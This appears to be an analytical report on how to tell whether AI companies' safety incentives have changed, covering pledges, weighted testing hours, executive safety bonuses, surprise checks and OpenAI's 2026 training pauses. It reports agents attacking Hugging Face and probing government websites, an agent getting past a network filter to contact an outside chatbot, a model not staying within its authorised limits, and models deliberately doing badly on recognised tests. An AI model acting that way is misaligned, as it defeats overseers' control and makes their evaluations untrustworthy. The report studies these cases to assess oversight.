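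The $1 billion pledges from Anthropic and Accenture have a similar problem. Each averages at least $200 million a year, which is a lot for a field made up mostly of small non-profits. But each company said only that it "expects" to invest the money, and it's unclear how much they would have spent anyway on testing models or building a consulting business. Comparing actual spending with a budget from before September 2026 would provide better evidence.

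Hours of testing have to be adjusted for what the testers could see. Mehta suggests multiplying each evaluator's hours by one weight for independence and another for access, with the access weight running from 0.2 for someone who can only send questions to the model to 1.0 for someone with full access to its internals. With equal independence, 1,000 hours of sending questions would count as 200, and 300 hours with full access would count as 300. Mehta says these weights are illustrative, and a company could keep disputing them. Weighted hours still give a better picture than raw hours, because a company could triple its raw total just by hiring more people to do the shallowest kind of test.

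#### Executive pay

Tying managers' pay to safety can change their incentives, but how much depends on the size of the bonus. If an executive can earn $100,000 for meeting a safety target but owns $500 million of company stock, a launch that raises the share price by 1 per cent is worth $5 million, fifty times as much as the bonus. A researcher should compare the bonus with everything else the executive gains from a launch, and check whether anyone has ever lost a bonus for missing a safety target.

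A company can also choose a bad target. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the site of a disaster that killed 11 people in 2010. It still paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010 and called that year its best for safety, because its bonus formula measured how often incidents happened and how severe they could have been. Paying executives at an AI company for reporting few incidents would give them a reason to look less hard for incidents.

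#### Conduct when nobody is watching

Perhaps the best evidence that a company's incentives have changed is good conduct where it didn't expect a check. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers discovered the higher emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditors would visit but not when the engineers would, and comparing the two sets of readings revealed the false reports.

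An AI researcher could compare how carefully a company tests the models it sends to outside evaluators with how carefully it tests those it uses only internally. However, Mehta cites research showing that advanced models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise, so a difference between test results and later behaviour may come from the model rather than a decision by the company.

Unannounced checks can also produce false alarms. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading might differ from one taken ten days later. The Gujarat researchers therefore made the same kind of check in both groups, so that ordinary variation would affect both. A single surprise visit to a single AI company could not show whether a bad result came from ordinary variation or bad practice. Embedded evaluators don't solve the problem by themselves, because everyone in the building knows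 they are there.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Delaying a product can cost a company much more than making a statement. OpenAI stopped or delayed important work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

- On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for the deployment of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its own post *Path to Astra*.
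- By 25 September it had said that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.
- On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

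These decisions count against the claim that nothing restrains AI companies. A company that always put its release schedule first would have fixed the most embarrassing fault and launched GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. The change is more informative because OpenAI had kept going through many earlier controversies.

The cost of the pauses is hard to estimate. At the $40 billion turnover in the earlier example, two weeks of sales would be worth about $1.5 billion, but OpenAI could keep selling its existing models while it stopped training new ones. It lost whatever it would have earned by having the next models sooner. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, since OpenAI had already built it, but OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra. A company may also be able to reuse much of the work on a shelved model in a later one.

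The bigger difficulty is that several causes would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction. But in the incentive model, these causes affect different quantities and produce different evidence.

| Possible cause | What it changes | What it should leave in the record |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own safety policy | The internal cost of going ahead | A written threshold that staff applied before the decision, including in cases that never became public |
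| The incidents themselves | The expected damage from another failure | A pause limited to the systems at fault, which ends when engineers have repaired them |
| Liability | The chance and size of a legal penalty | Legal advice before the decision, and a pause that follows the company's legal risks |
| Reputation | The loss of customers, staff and investors | Discussion of press coverage or customers, and less caution when attention falls |

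The public record doesn't show which cause mattered most. The September pause covered all of OpenAI's most capable models, so a repair to one faulty system can't fully explain it. News reports also differ on the immediate trigger. Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. A private failure in a training run would suggest that OpenAI was acting on its own standards, while the probing of government websites would suggest that it was responding to legal and political risk.

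Liability was a serious concern by then. California sued OpenAI in mid-November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen a lawsuit after the July attack, although this one came too late to have caused the August pause. The company was also preparing to raise money, and investors might have disliked another break-in more than a late product.

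Why OpenAI paused matters because it determines how long the restraint will last. If OpenAI feared lawsuits, legislators can strengthen that restraint by raising penalties or making it easier to sue. If it stopped because of bad publicity, it may be less careful about failures that outsiders don't hear about. OpenAI stopped for a few weeks in response to specific failures and did not promise to wait for its competitors, so its pauses don't show that Anthropic was wrong to drop its own pledge to pause.

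A future failure known only inside the company would be a better test. If OpenAI's records showed that it had delayed a valuable model after a private test result, without an incident, a lawsuit or a press report, its safety policy would be the most likely cause of the delay. METR's access to the monitoring records of OpenAI's largest training run might reveal such a case, or one in which the company went ahead despite seeing a similar warning.
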